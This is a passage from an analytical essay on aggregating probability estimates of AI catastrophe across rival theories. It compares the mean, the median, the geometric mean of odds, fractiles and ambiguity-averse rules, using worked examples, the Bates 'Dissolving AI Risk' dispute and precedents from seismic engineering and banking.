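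Chappell replied in a comment on Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular probability. He added that sceptics can't simply assume that their own starting probabilities are the right default. Chappell and Thorstad both have a point about theory D. If its weight is 5%, it does supply most of the mean, and pointing out that it is probably false doesn't change that. But the 5% needs as much support as any other number in the table, and the severity of the theory's prediction doesn't support it.

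Unlikely gains can dominate the mean in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI brings extra benefits worth ten times everything at stake in the original example. The expected gain is 50% of the original stakes, about ten times the expected loss of 4.9%. A government using the mean to choose between building the system and abandoning it for good would build it because of one unlikely theory. The median would leave out this gain, as it leaves out theory D.

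The choice about delay is more complicated because a catastrophe would also destroy the extra benefits. Suppose delay loses 2% of them, as it does of everything else. The result depends on which theories of AI include the extra benefits. The percentages below are shares of the original stakes.

| When the 5% chance of the gain arises | Expected loss from delay | Expected benefit of halving the risk | Delay? |
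|---|---|---|---|
| Only under theory A | 3.0% | 2.5% | No |
| Equally often under every theory | 3.0% | 3.6% | Yes |
| Only under theory D | 3.0% | 22% | Yes |

If the gain arises only when AI is benign, it reverses the government's decision to delay. If the gain is unrelated to the danger, both sides of the comparison grow by half and the government still delays. The case for delay is strongest if only the AI described in theory D is capable enough to produce such benefits. Someone who cites enormous gains as a reason to hurry is therefore assuming something about how risky the AI producing them would be.

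### Reporting, trimming and capping

The mildest remedy is to publish each theory's share of the mean alongside the mean. Officials would see that their decision depends on theory D and could ask what supports its weight. But the shares are easy to manipulate. An analyst could divide theory D into ten equally weighted variants with the same risk. Each would supply about 8% of the mean, and none would stand out. Publishing the shares also leaves officials with the same decision as before.

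Other remedies change the mean itself. An analyst can trim the distribution by discarding the highest risk estimates and rescaling the remaining weights, or cap the risk estimate from any one theory.

| Treatment | Resulting mean | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | Yes |
| Discard the highest 1% of the weight | 4.1% | Yes |
| Discard the highest 2% | 3.3% | No |
| Discard the highest 5% | 0.9% | No |
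| Cap every theory's risk at 50% | 3.4% | No |
| Cap every theory's risk at 10% | 1.4% | No |

Trimming 1% leads to a different decision from trimming 2%, and the example gives no reason to prefer either. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed thresholds below which people should ignore a probability, but these are far too low to exclude theory D. Thorstad lists about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton.

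A higher threshold would have to apply to theories, and their weights depend on how finely the analyst divides them. A rule that dropped every theory weighted under 6% would remove theory D. If the analyst first divided theory A into ten versions weighted 5.5% each, the same rule would remove all of theory A too.

Some engineers would trim earlier, when choosing what goes into the tree. Structure magazine's *myth of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, an opinion piece, urges analysts to limit the number of opinions they consider and gradually replace empirical models with physics-based ones. Better physics would reduce the uncertainty, but consulting fewer experts would only make the results look more certain, unless there was a good reason to leave out the ones who disagreed.

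A cap makes more sense if something in the world limits the quantity, as the size of a fault limits how large its earthquakes can be. No comparable fact limits the risk from AI to 10% or 50%. A cap can also hide real improvements. If extra safety work cut the risk under theory D from 80% to 40%, an analyst with a 10% cap would enter 10% both before and after.

Trimming has a similar effect on research. A government that used the full mean would value a perfect test for theory D at 1.47% of everything at stake. If it instead discards the highest 5% of the weight, it will deploy without delay and see no reason to pay for the test, even though the test could show whether discarding theory D was a mistake.

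## The median and the geometric mean of odds

Officials who distrust theory D's influence can keep every theory at its full weight, instead of trimming the distribution, and use a summary that responds less to the extremes, such as the median or the geometric mean of odds. In the four-theory example, the median is 0.1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.45%, compared with a mean of 4.9%. Each of the three is the best figure to report under some penalty for error, so choosing one means deciding which errors matter.

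### Penalties for error

The median is the risk that is as likely to be too high as too low. With only four theories, the balance is rough. The median here is 0.1%, which has a 55% chance of being exactly right and a 45% chance of being too low. It can't be too high because no theory gives a lower risk.

Suppose an analyst must report one figure for the risk and is penalized according to the gap between that figure and the risk under the true theory. If the penalty is the size of the gap, the best report is the median. Raising the figure slightly increases the error under every theory below it and reduces the error under every theory above it, so the best figure is the one where the weights on the two sides balance. If the penalty is the square of the gap, large errors count for much more and the best report is the mean. If the penalty is the square of the gap in log-odds, the best report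 is the geometric mean of odds.

| Figure reported | Expected error, in percentage points | Expected squared error | Expected squared error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.1% | 4.76 | 322 | 6.6 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 0.45% | 4.79 | 319 | 4.3 |
| Mean, 4.9% | 7.54 | 299 | 10.2 |

A government deciding whether to delay faces a different penalty from all of these. With an estimate of 0.1%, it deploys. It loses nothing under theories A and B, where deploying is right, but under theory D it loses 38% of everything at stake. Averaged over the four theories, acting on the median loses 1.95% compared with always making the right choice, while acting on the mean loses 1.52%.

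Forecasters are usually scored against outcomes, because in practice people learn only whether the catastrophe happened, not the risk within the true theory. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the weights in the example are right, the mean has the best expected score on both. Its expected logarithmic penalty is 0.19, compared with 0.27 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.34 for the median.

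### Decision theories built on quantiles

Some economists have built theories of rational choice on quantiles, another name for fractiles. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed that a person might choose the option with the highest value at some fixed quantile of utility, such as the median, instead of the highest average. In the notation of *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026), a person prefers option X to option Y when

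Q_τ[U(X)] ≥ Q_τ[U(Y)]

where U is utility and Q_τ is the quantile at level τ, a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5 the person compares medians.

Rostek derived the rule from axioms about choice in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010). She showed that it includes two older rules as extremes, which are picking the option with the best worst case (the lowest quantile) and picking the option with the best best case (the highest quantile). De Castro and Galvao extended the approach to choices over time in *Dynamic Quantile Models* (2018).

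The main attraction is that the rule needs very little information about values. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that a quantile maximiser only has to rank the outcomes, whereas someone who maximises expected utility must also say how much better one outcome is than another. Quantiles also remain well defined when the distribution has such heavy tails that the average does not exist. Manski and Mullahy have since applied the idea to public decisions, including health spending, in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*

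The point about heavy tails doesn't help with AI risk, since a probability can't exceed 100% and its mean always exists. Needing only a ranking looks more useful, because officials could agree that extinction is worse than a delay without agreeing how much worse. But the rule also gives strange advice because it uses only a ranking. Deploying now has a 95.1% chance of preserving all the value at stake and a 4.9% chance of preserving none. Delaying has a 97.6% chance of preserving 98% of the value and a 2.4% chance of preserving none. Someone who maximises the median compares 100% with 98% and deploys.

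The same person would deploy even if the risk were 49% and the delay removed all of it, because the median outcome would still be no catastrophe. Using a lower quantile doesn't reliably fix this. In the original example, delay is the better option only if the quantile τ is between about 2.4% and 4.9%. Below that range, both options have a value of zero at that quantile, so someone who looks only at the worst case is indifferent between them.

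*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* also notes that quantiles lack two useful properties of the mean. The quantile of a sum need not equal the sum of the quantiles, as the example of two companies' systems showed. Quantiles also fail the law of iterated expectation, which for the mean says that the average of the possible future estimates equals the present one. Suppose again that researchers are about to learn whether wrong goals are common. There is a 15% chance that the median will rise to 5% and an 85% chance that it will stay at 0.1%. Its average value after the news is therefore 0.84%, about eight times the figure that officials using the median report today.

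### The median's jump

DOE and EPA both worried that a few extreme results could make the mean unstable. The median can also be unstable, but because of the middle of the distribution rather than the extremes.

| Change to the weights | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.45% | 4.86% |
| Move 6 points from A to B | 1% | 0.51% | 4.91% |
| Move 1 point from A to D | 0.1% | 0.49% | 5.65% |

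Moving six points of weight from theory A to theory B leaves A with 49%, so the running total passes 50% at B. The median rises tenfold, although A and B both describe a fairly safe world and the mean hardly changes. Six points is less than the error of ten or more that McGuire allowed for in experts' largest weights. Moving one point from A to D does not change the median, although most people would consider it much worse news.

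The jump is this large because the example has no risk estimates between 0.1% and 1%. A tree with thousands of branches would usually have a smoother distribution. If the risks followed a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile was 1,000 times its 5th, moving six percentage points of weight from below the median to well above it would raise the median by about 37%. But AI researchers tend to argue about a handful of distinct theories, and large gaps between the theories' risk estimates are normal. A median close to such a gap can depend on a difference in weights that no expert could defend.

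### Pooling forecasters

Much of the support for the geometric mean of odds comes from forecasting, where the task is to combine several people's estimates of the same event. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% and another, who may have inside information, puts it at 0.1%. The ordinary mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the second forecaster's figure falls to 0.01%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.33%. The geometric mean of odds therefore makes more use of a confident forecaster's knowledge, if the confidence is justified.

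The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both forecasters see a warning sign that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten, which raises their estimates to 52.6% and 1.0%. The geometric mean of odds is then 9.5% in either order, while the ordinary mean gives 34.7% if they pool first and 26.8% if they update first. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and among rules that give every forecaster equal weight, only the geometric mean of odds is known to have it.

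This argument is weaker against averaging over theories. The ordinary mean gave two answers because the two forecasters kept equal weights after the warning. If the estimates came from rival theories, the warning would also be evidence about which theory was true, because a warning was more likely under the theory that put the risk at 10%. That theory's weight would rise from 50% to 65%, and the mean would be 34.7% in either order.

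The geometric mean of odds has a good forecasting record. Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions and found that it beat the ordinary mean and the median. A version that pushed the pooled odds further from even did better, probably because the forecasters were underconfident. The ranking was the same on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives the scores with and without extra weight on recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

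| Method | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Weighting mattered more than the choice of method, since the ordinary mean of recent forecasts beat the geometric mean of all forecasts. Pushing the odds toward the extremes gave mixed results on Metaculus, slightly improving the Brier score but worsening the logarithmic score. In an older experiment with 11 groups of four people answering trivia questions, Seaver (1978) found little difference between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds. However, the estimates stayed between 5% and 95%, where the two methods usually give similar answers.

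These comparisons don't test the methods on very rare events. If an event does not happen, the Brier penalties for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are 0.0001 and 0.000001, which would be too small to noticeably change an average over hundreds of ordinary questions. A method could score best in these comparisons and still be badly wrong about the small probabilities that decisions about catastrophe depend on.

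### Acting on a pooled estimate

The more serious objection arises when someone acts on the pooled figure. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and a gamble is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the ordinary mean of 5.05%, which beats the certain 10, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of odds, which does not.

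If the second expert's estimate drops to one in a billion, the geometric mean falls to about 1 in 95,000. The gamble would then be worth less than 10 even if the prize rose to 500,000. To accept that valuation, the decision-maker must think the first expert's 10% has only about one chance in 9,500 of being right. That may be reasonable if the second expert has seen decisive evidence, but not if the decision-maker can't tell which expert to believe. An estimate of exactly zero would reduce the pooled figure to zero, whatever anyone else thought.

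The same thing happens with theories. Suppose new research shows that the risk under theory A is 0.0001% instead of 0.1%. The mean in the four-theory example would fall only from 4.86% to 4.80%, because theory A contributed little to it. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.45% to 0.01%, even though the research provides no evidence about theory D and the expected loss from deploying the system would hardly change.

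A card game shows how averaging estimates differs from combining the evidence behind them. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and each looks only at their own card. The first two players each estimate a 50% chance that the third has the king. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it. The correct combined estimate is therefore 100%, but any average of 50% and 50% is 50%. People's estimates are evidence, and the right way to combine them depends on what each person knows and how much of that knowledge overlaps.

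Averaging over theories has no such complication if exactly one theory is true and the weights already reflect all the evidence. The probability of catastrophe is then the ordinary weighted mean of the theories' estimates, and defenders of the geometric mean of odds generally accept this for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Estimating AI risk often involves both pooling experts' judgments and averaging over theories. An official could first pool the experts' judgments about the weight of each theory and the risk within it, adjusting for shared evidence, and then take the ordinary mean across the theories. Pooling everyone's final estimate in one step hides whether the experts disagree about the weights or about the risk within each theory.

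### From the Fermi paradox to AI

This confusion was central to a dispute that began in 2022, when the health economist Alex Bates analysed AI risk using a method from the search for alien life. The Fermi paradox is that our galaxy seems to have enough stars to produce many civilisations, yet we see none. Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the share of planets on which life arises.

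Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using single best guesses for uncertain factors. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation around each of 100 billion stars. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the expected number of civilisations is 100 and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

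For a more realistic estimate, Sandberg and colleagues collected published values for each factor in the Drake equation. They picked one value for each factor at random, multiplied them together and repeated this many times. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of fewer than one. Scott Alexander gave a simpler example in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018). If God flipped a coin to decide between 10 billion alien civilisations and none, the mean would be 5 billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising.

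Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied the same method to the chance that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) would cause a catastrophe. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, which put the risk at 15% once AGI exists. Bates adapted Carlsmith's six premises into a survey and recruited 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents answered each question on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

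| Step | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
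| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by drawing one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The geometric mean of odds of these forecasts was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure, while their ordinary mean was 9.7%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%.

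Bates attributed the result to the way probabilities multiply. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%. A final step at 100% can't make up for the low one, because multiplying by 100% doesn't change the product. A few low answers therefore produce many low products, and he thought forecasters didn't intuitively allow for this.

### The coin-flip objection

Readers quickly objected to the headline number. One imagined tossing a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one with a 99% chance of heads and the other with a 1% chance, and then tossing the chosen coin. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so heads and tails don't add up to 100%. Bates answered that he had taken the geometric mean of odds, which gives 50% here.

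A second version of the objection still holds after that correction. Someone wins a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with equal probability. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, and a gambler who cares about expected winnings should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, which implies an expected loss of about $11 on the same bet.

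Another reader argued from the essay's own distribution, in which 7.6% of the synthetic forecasts had a risk above 35%. If these forecasts represent possible worlds, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%. Theory D sets a lower bound on the mean in the same way in the four-theory example.

The Fermi analogy also supports the critics. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the galaxy is empty, and the mean number of civilisations is a poor guide to that. They therefore took the ordinary mean of the probability of an empty galaxy over the possible values of the unknown factors. The equivalent for AI is to average the probability of catastrophe over the possible worlds, which gives 9.7%. The mean is misleading in Alexander's example because the coin determines the number of civilisations. If a coin instead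 determined whether the risk of extinction was 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone saw the result would be 18%.

When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the simulation did not lower the mean. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the survey answers gives 9.74% without any simulation. The 18.7% in the table was higher because Bates pooled the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds before multiplying. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, came entirely from the choice of summary.

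### The objection to independent steps

A separate criticism was that Bates had mixed different people's answers as if the steps were unrelated. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If each step's answer is instead drawn independently from the two forecasters, the mean falls to 2.6%. Of the 64 possible combinations, 62 are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either forecaster. But if their disagreement reflects some underlying fact, such as how capable AI will become, learning that one was right about the first step should make that forecaster more credible about the rest.

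Bates had named correlated steps as a weakness in the essay. He checked the survey and found more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the step about the difficulty of alignment. He also merged some steps into a four-step model and still found many low-risk worlds. When a reader suggested multiplying each respondent's six answers together, Bates supplied the figures for a direct comparison.

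| Summary | Each respondent's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Bates accepted that mixing the answers might have reduced his result by about half, but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the geometric mean. In the table, the choice of summary changes the result by a factor of six or more, while mixing the answers changes it by a factor of less than two. But the ordinary mean mattered most for the contest, because the Future Fund regarded an estimate below 7% or above 35% as a major change. Both ordinary means are between 7% and 35%, and both geometric means are outside that range.

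The low figures also depended on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He had already changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because those answers would otherwise give odds of zero or infinity. An answer of 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

The respondents' direct estimates raise a further problem. Pooled with the geometric mean of odds, they gave 23.2%, ten times the figure from multiplying each person's own probabilities for the steps. Bates took the gap as a sign that people reason badly about chains of probabilities. This is plausible, but respondents may also have failed to assume, as each question required, that the earlier steps had happened, which would make their later answers too low. Some critics added that catastrophe could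 come by routes outside the six steps, so a person's overall estimate should exceed the product. Bates agreed that the structure of the model needed its own analysis.

### Bates's defence and later reactions

Bates said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his main point was the distribution. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some houses have faulty wiring. The average chance of fire might be 10% a year, but it is 50% for a house wired by a certain bad electrician and 1% for any other. The owner should first find out who did the wiring, then sell or rewire the house if it is dangerous and do very little if it is safe.

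This is a good argument for researching which theory is true, since the value of that research depends on the whole distribution, but it doesn't justify acting on 1.6% in the meantime. An owner who has to buy insurance today and can't find out who wired the house faces a 10% chance of fire.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran its own contest and received 135 entries. Bates's essay was one of two winners of a $25,000 third prize (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, so the prize doesn't settle which summary was right.

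Critics still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some thought the headline should have been 9.7%. A defender of the geometric mean of odds thought the mistake was treating the steps as independent, and would have pooled each respondent's overall estimate instead. He also complained that the ordinary mean gives too much influence to one alarmed forecaster, who can keep the average of ten people near 10% even if the other nine see almost no risk.

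The right summary depends on what the 42 sets of answers represent. If they are evidence from people who know different things, the geometric mean of odds is a defensible way to pool them, although the forecasting record only indirectly supports using it on a question like this. If they describe the worlds we might be living in, as Bates's conclusion assumes, the ordinary mean is right. That mean was 17.3% before he mixed the answers.

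Treating safeguards as independent can lower an estimate in the same way. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds, and warns that two layers that fail together may be only one. If four layers each have a 10% chance of failing, the risk is 1 in 10,000 when they are independent, but 1 in 100 when they form two independent pairs and the layers within each pair always fail together. Multiplying the failure probabilities can therefore understate the risk when one hidden fact drives several failures, and switching from the mean to the median would not correct this.

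## Upper fractiles and other rules that add caution

The median and the geometric mean of odds both shrink theory D's influence on a decision. Some people instead want a figure that becomes more cautious when the theories disagree. Nuclear engineers sometimes use the 84th fractile for this, while economists and philosophers have devised rules that penalise disagreement directly. The 84th fractile adds caution in many earthquake studies, but in the four-theory example it is only 1%, about a fifth of the mean.

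### Confidence that the risk is below a limit

A regulator who limits the 84th fractile to 1% requires theories with at least 84% of the weight to put the risk at 1% or less. The chance that the true risk is over the limit is then at most 16%. A limit on the mean doesn't guarantee this. If a theory with 90% of the weight puts the risk at 1.1%, and one with 10% puts it at 0.1%, the mean is exactly 1%, but there is a 90% chance that the true risk is over the limit.

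The difference matters when the limit is a legal standard or a promise to the public, because people then want to know whether the system meets it. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas say designers can allow for epistemic uncertainty by using the mean or the 84th fractile. They note that greater uncertainty generally raises the assessed level of earthquake shaking, which leads to a more expensive design, a more complicated safety case or a higher accepted risk.

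The assurance covers how likely the risk is to exceed the limit, but not how far it could exceed it. The system in the four-theory example would pass a 1% limit on the 84th fractile however high the risk was under theory D.

### A reason to do better research

Some engineers also want upper fractiles to give plant owners a reason to learn more. The American standard for nuclear structures sets a target for the mean annual probability of failure, such as one in 100,000 for safety-related structures. Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor (2019), in *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake*, object that this target gives owners no explicit reason to investigate a site thoroughly and can even discourage them. In their example of a soil layer over hard rock, shaking peaks at about 15 Hz, and the case with the least knowledge of the soil had the weakest design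 shaking there. Uncertainty about the soil's resonant frequency spreads the peak in the average over a wider band of frequencies, which lowers it.

Hashemi and colleagues would instead use the 84th fractile of the failure probability, calibrated so that the design for a well-investigated site does not change. The table gives the results for their soil example.

| Uncertainty about site and structure | Mean annual failure probability under the proposal |
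|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| Moderate | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| High | 0.73 in 100,000 |

They also tried the method on three buildings at a nuclear plant in the central or eastern United States. It reduced the design shaking by 11% for a building with a detailed computer model and increased it by 9.5% for another with a crude model. Most of each change came from quality scores that the engineers had assigned to the modelling methods by judgment.

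The rule allows a higher risk when the risk is better understood. In the table, the well-understood plant has nearly 1.8 times the mean failure probability of the poorly understood one. If a failure at either plant would do the same harm, the rule allows more expected harm at the well-understood plant.

The rule also rewards analysts for reporting little uncertainty, even if they know little. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe a 2014 comparison of earthquake studies in which the 84th-fractile shaking was about 2.5 times the 16th in the most elaborate studies, compared with about 1.6 times in some simpler regional and national ones. The simpler studies had probably left out uncertainties that the elaborate ones included, and a rule based on the 84th fractile would have favoured them for leaving them out.

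With a few distinct theories, the incentive can disappear or reverse. The next table shows what happens if researchers rule out one of the four theories and scale up the weights on the rest.

| Finding | Mean | 84th fractile | 95th fractile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.9% | 1% | 5% |
| Theory D is false | 0.9% | 1% | 5% |
| Theory C is false | 4.8% | 1% | 80% |

Ruling out theory D would be the best possible news about the system, but it would not change either fractile. Ruling out theory C would raise the 95th fractile from 5% to 80%, because A and B would then have just under 95% of the weight. A developer regulated by the 95th fractile would therefore have reason to avoid research that might disprove theory C.

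### When the 84th fractile is below the mean

In a lognormal distribution, the 84th fractile is about e^σ times the median and the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is again the standard deviation of the logarithm. The ratio of the fractile to the mean is therefore about exp(σ − σ²/2). It peaks at σ = 1 and falls below 1 when σ exceeds 2.

| σ | 84th fractile ÷ median | 84th fractile ÷ mean | 95th fractile ÷ mean |
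|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Hashemi and colleagues put σ at 1.0 to 1.5 for the annual failure probability at a typical site in the central and eastern United States. In that range, designing for the 84th fractile adds a margin of about 50% over the mean. When the disagreement is much wider, the 84th fractile falls below the mean and is therefore more permissive, which is why the Livermore mean could lie above the 85th percentile. The risks given by the AI theories in the example differ by a factor of 800, so an official who switched from the mean to the 84th fractile to be more careful would stop delaying the system.

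A higher fractile does not give a moderate margin of caution either, because the result jumps from 5%, barely above the mean, at the 95th fractile to 80% at the 96th.

### Fractiles stacked on fractiles

Estimates of AI risk often multiply several uncertain quantities. A cautious analyst may take an upper fractile of each, but the margins then compound. Suppose the risk is the product of three independent quantities, each lognormal with σ = 1. The 95th fractile of each is 5.2 times its median, so multiplying the three fractiles gives 139 times the median risk. That is the 99.8th fractile of the risk. The 95th, which the analyst meant to report, is only 17 times the median.

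Less extreme fractiles compound too. With six such quantities, using the 84th fractile of each gives the 99.3rd fractile of the product. Carlsmith's high-end estimate of about 40% combines high values for the premises, so it is probably at a much higher fractile than the value for any single premise.

If one hidden fact drives all the quantities up or down together, stacking is correct because the product of the 95th fractiles is the 95th fractile of the product. The size of the margin therefore depends on correlations that the analyst may never have examined. The size is even harder to know when one team adds a margin to the threat, another to the safeguards, and a regulator to the final figure. An official who wants a margin can see its size by carrying the full distributions through the calculation and adding the margin once, at the end.

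### The average loss beyond a fractile

Banks had a related problem with fractiles of loss, which describe the distribution of outcomes instead of the distribution of risk across theories. If two independent activities each have a 4% chance of disaster, each has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95th-fractile loss is zero. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the 95th-fractile loss for the pair is one disaster, but a supervisor who checked each activity separately would record no loss.

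Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging all the losses beyond the fractile. In the worst 5% of outcomes for one activity, there is a disaster in four cases out of five, so its expected shortfall is 0.8 disasters. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of a 0.16% chance of two disasters and a 4.84% chance of one:

(0.16 × 2 + 4.84 × 1) ÷ 5 = 1.03 disasters

This is less than 1.6, the sum of the two separate figures. The expected shortfall of a whole is never more than the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls, so a supervisor who adds up those figures cannot underestimate the total.

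Bank regulators used to base the capital that banks hold against trading losses on value at risk, a fractile that losses should exceed only 1% of the time. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided that this measure did not capture the size of losses in the tail. A bank could take positions with a small chance of ruin and hold little capital against them. The committee's 2016 rules for market risk replaced the 99% fractile with expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same (2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations), so the change mainly affects banks whose losses have heavier tails.

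The same average works across theories of AI. In the four-theory example, the 16% of the weight with the highest risks consists of all of D, all of C and one point of B, and the average risk within it is

(5 × 80% + 10 × 5% + 1 × 1%) ÷ 16 = 28%

The 84th fractile is 1% at the same cut-off. Averaging over the worst half of the weight gives 9.6%, and averaging over the worst 5% gives 80%. These averages can't fall below the mean, so averaging over the worst part of the weight always adds caution, which the fractile doesn't always do.

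Expected shortfall depends heavily on the extreme tail, the least familiar part of the distribution. A supervisor can test a 99% fractile by counting how often losses exceed it, but testing an average of rare losses takes much more data. Under the Basel rules, supervisors still check banks' models by counting breaches of value at risk, which is a fractile of this kind. Neither test is possible for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

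Expected shortfall would also be a poor guide to a decision on its own. In the AI example, the worst 5% of outcomes would be almost entirely catastrophe. An official who cared only about that 5% would accept a delay that halved the risk even if it lost 94% of everything at stake, because the other 95% of cases, in which things go well, would not count. And once the mean risk exceeds 5%, the expected shortfall is a total loss, so it is the same for a 10% risk as for a 50% risk. Banks use the measure to decide how much capital to hold rather than to choose investments.

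### Aversion to disagreement between theories

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment is the usual starting point for rules that penalise disagreement. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one-third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think the probability of black is above one-third. No single probability fits both choices, but ambiguity aversion explains them, because both avoid betting on the unknown proportion.

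Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji modelled this preference in 2005. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, a person in their "smooth" model calculates the expected utility of an option under each theory, transforms each result with a function φ and averages the transformed values using the theories' weights:

value = w₁φ(U₁) + w₂φ(U₂) + … + wₙφ(Uₙ)

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility and only the mean risk matters. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, a loss under one theory outweighs an equal gain under an equally weighted theory. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), the degree of concavity represents aversion to spread in expected utilities.

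A common choice is φ(U) = −e^(−aU), where a is the strength of the aversion. Set the utility of a catastrophe at 0 and of no catastrophe at 1, so that U = 1 − p under a theory with risk p. The person then treats the option like one with a known risk of

(1/a) × ln(w₁e^(ap₁) + w₂e^(ap₂) + … + wₙe^(apₙ))

With a = 5, the four terms in the bracket are 0.553, 0.315, 0.128 and 2.730, which add up to 3.726. Its natural logarithm is 1.315, and dividing by 5 gives 26%. The official treats a mean risk of 4.9% as if it were a known risk of 26%.

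| Strength of aversion | Equivalent known risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 50% |
| No limit | 80% |

Halving the risk under every theory lowers the equivalent known risk from 26% to 5.9% at strength 5. The official would therefore accept a delay that lost up to 20% of everything at stake, compared with 2.4% for an official who uses the mean. If the weights are right, most of a 20% loss would be wasted on average.

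The example doesn't show that 5 is the right strength, and judgments about simpler cases are a poor guide. Someone with a strength of 5 would treat an even chance of a 0% or a 20% risk like a known risk of 12.4%, which many people would find reasonable given the mean of 10%. But in the four-theory example, the same strength multiplies the mean by more than five. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the theories. Splitting D into one theory on which catastrophe is certain and another on which it is impossible raises the result from 26% to 39%.

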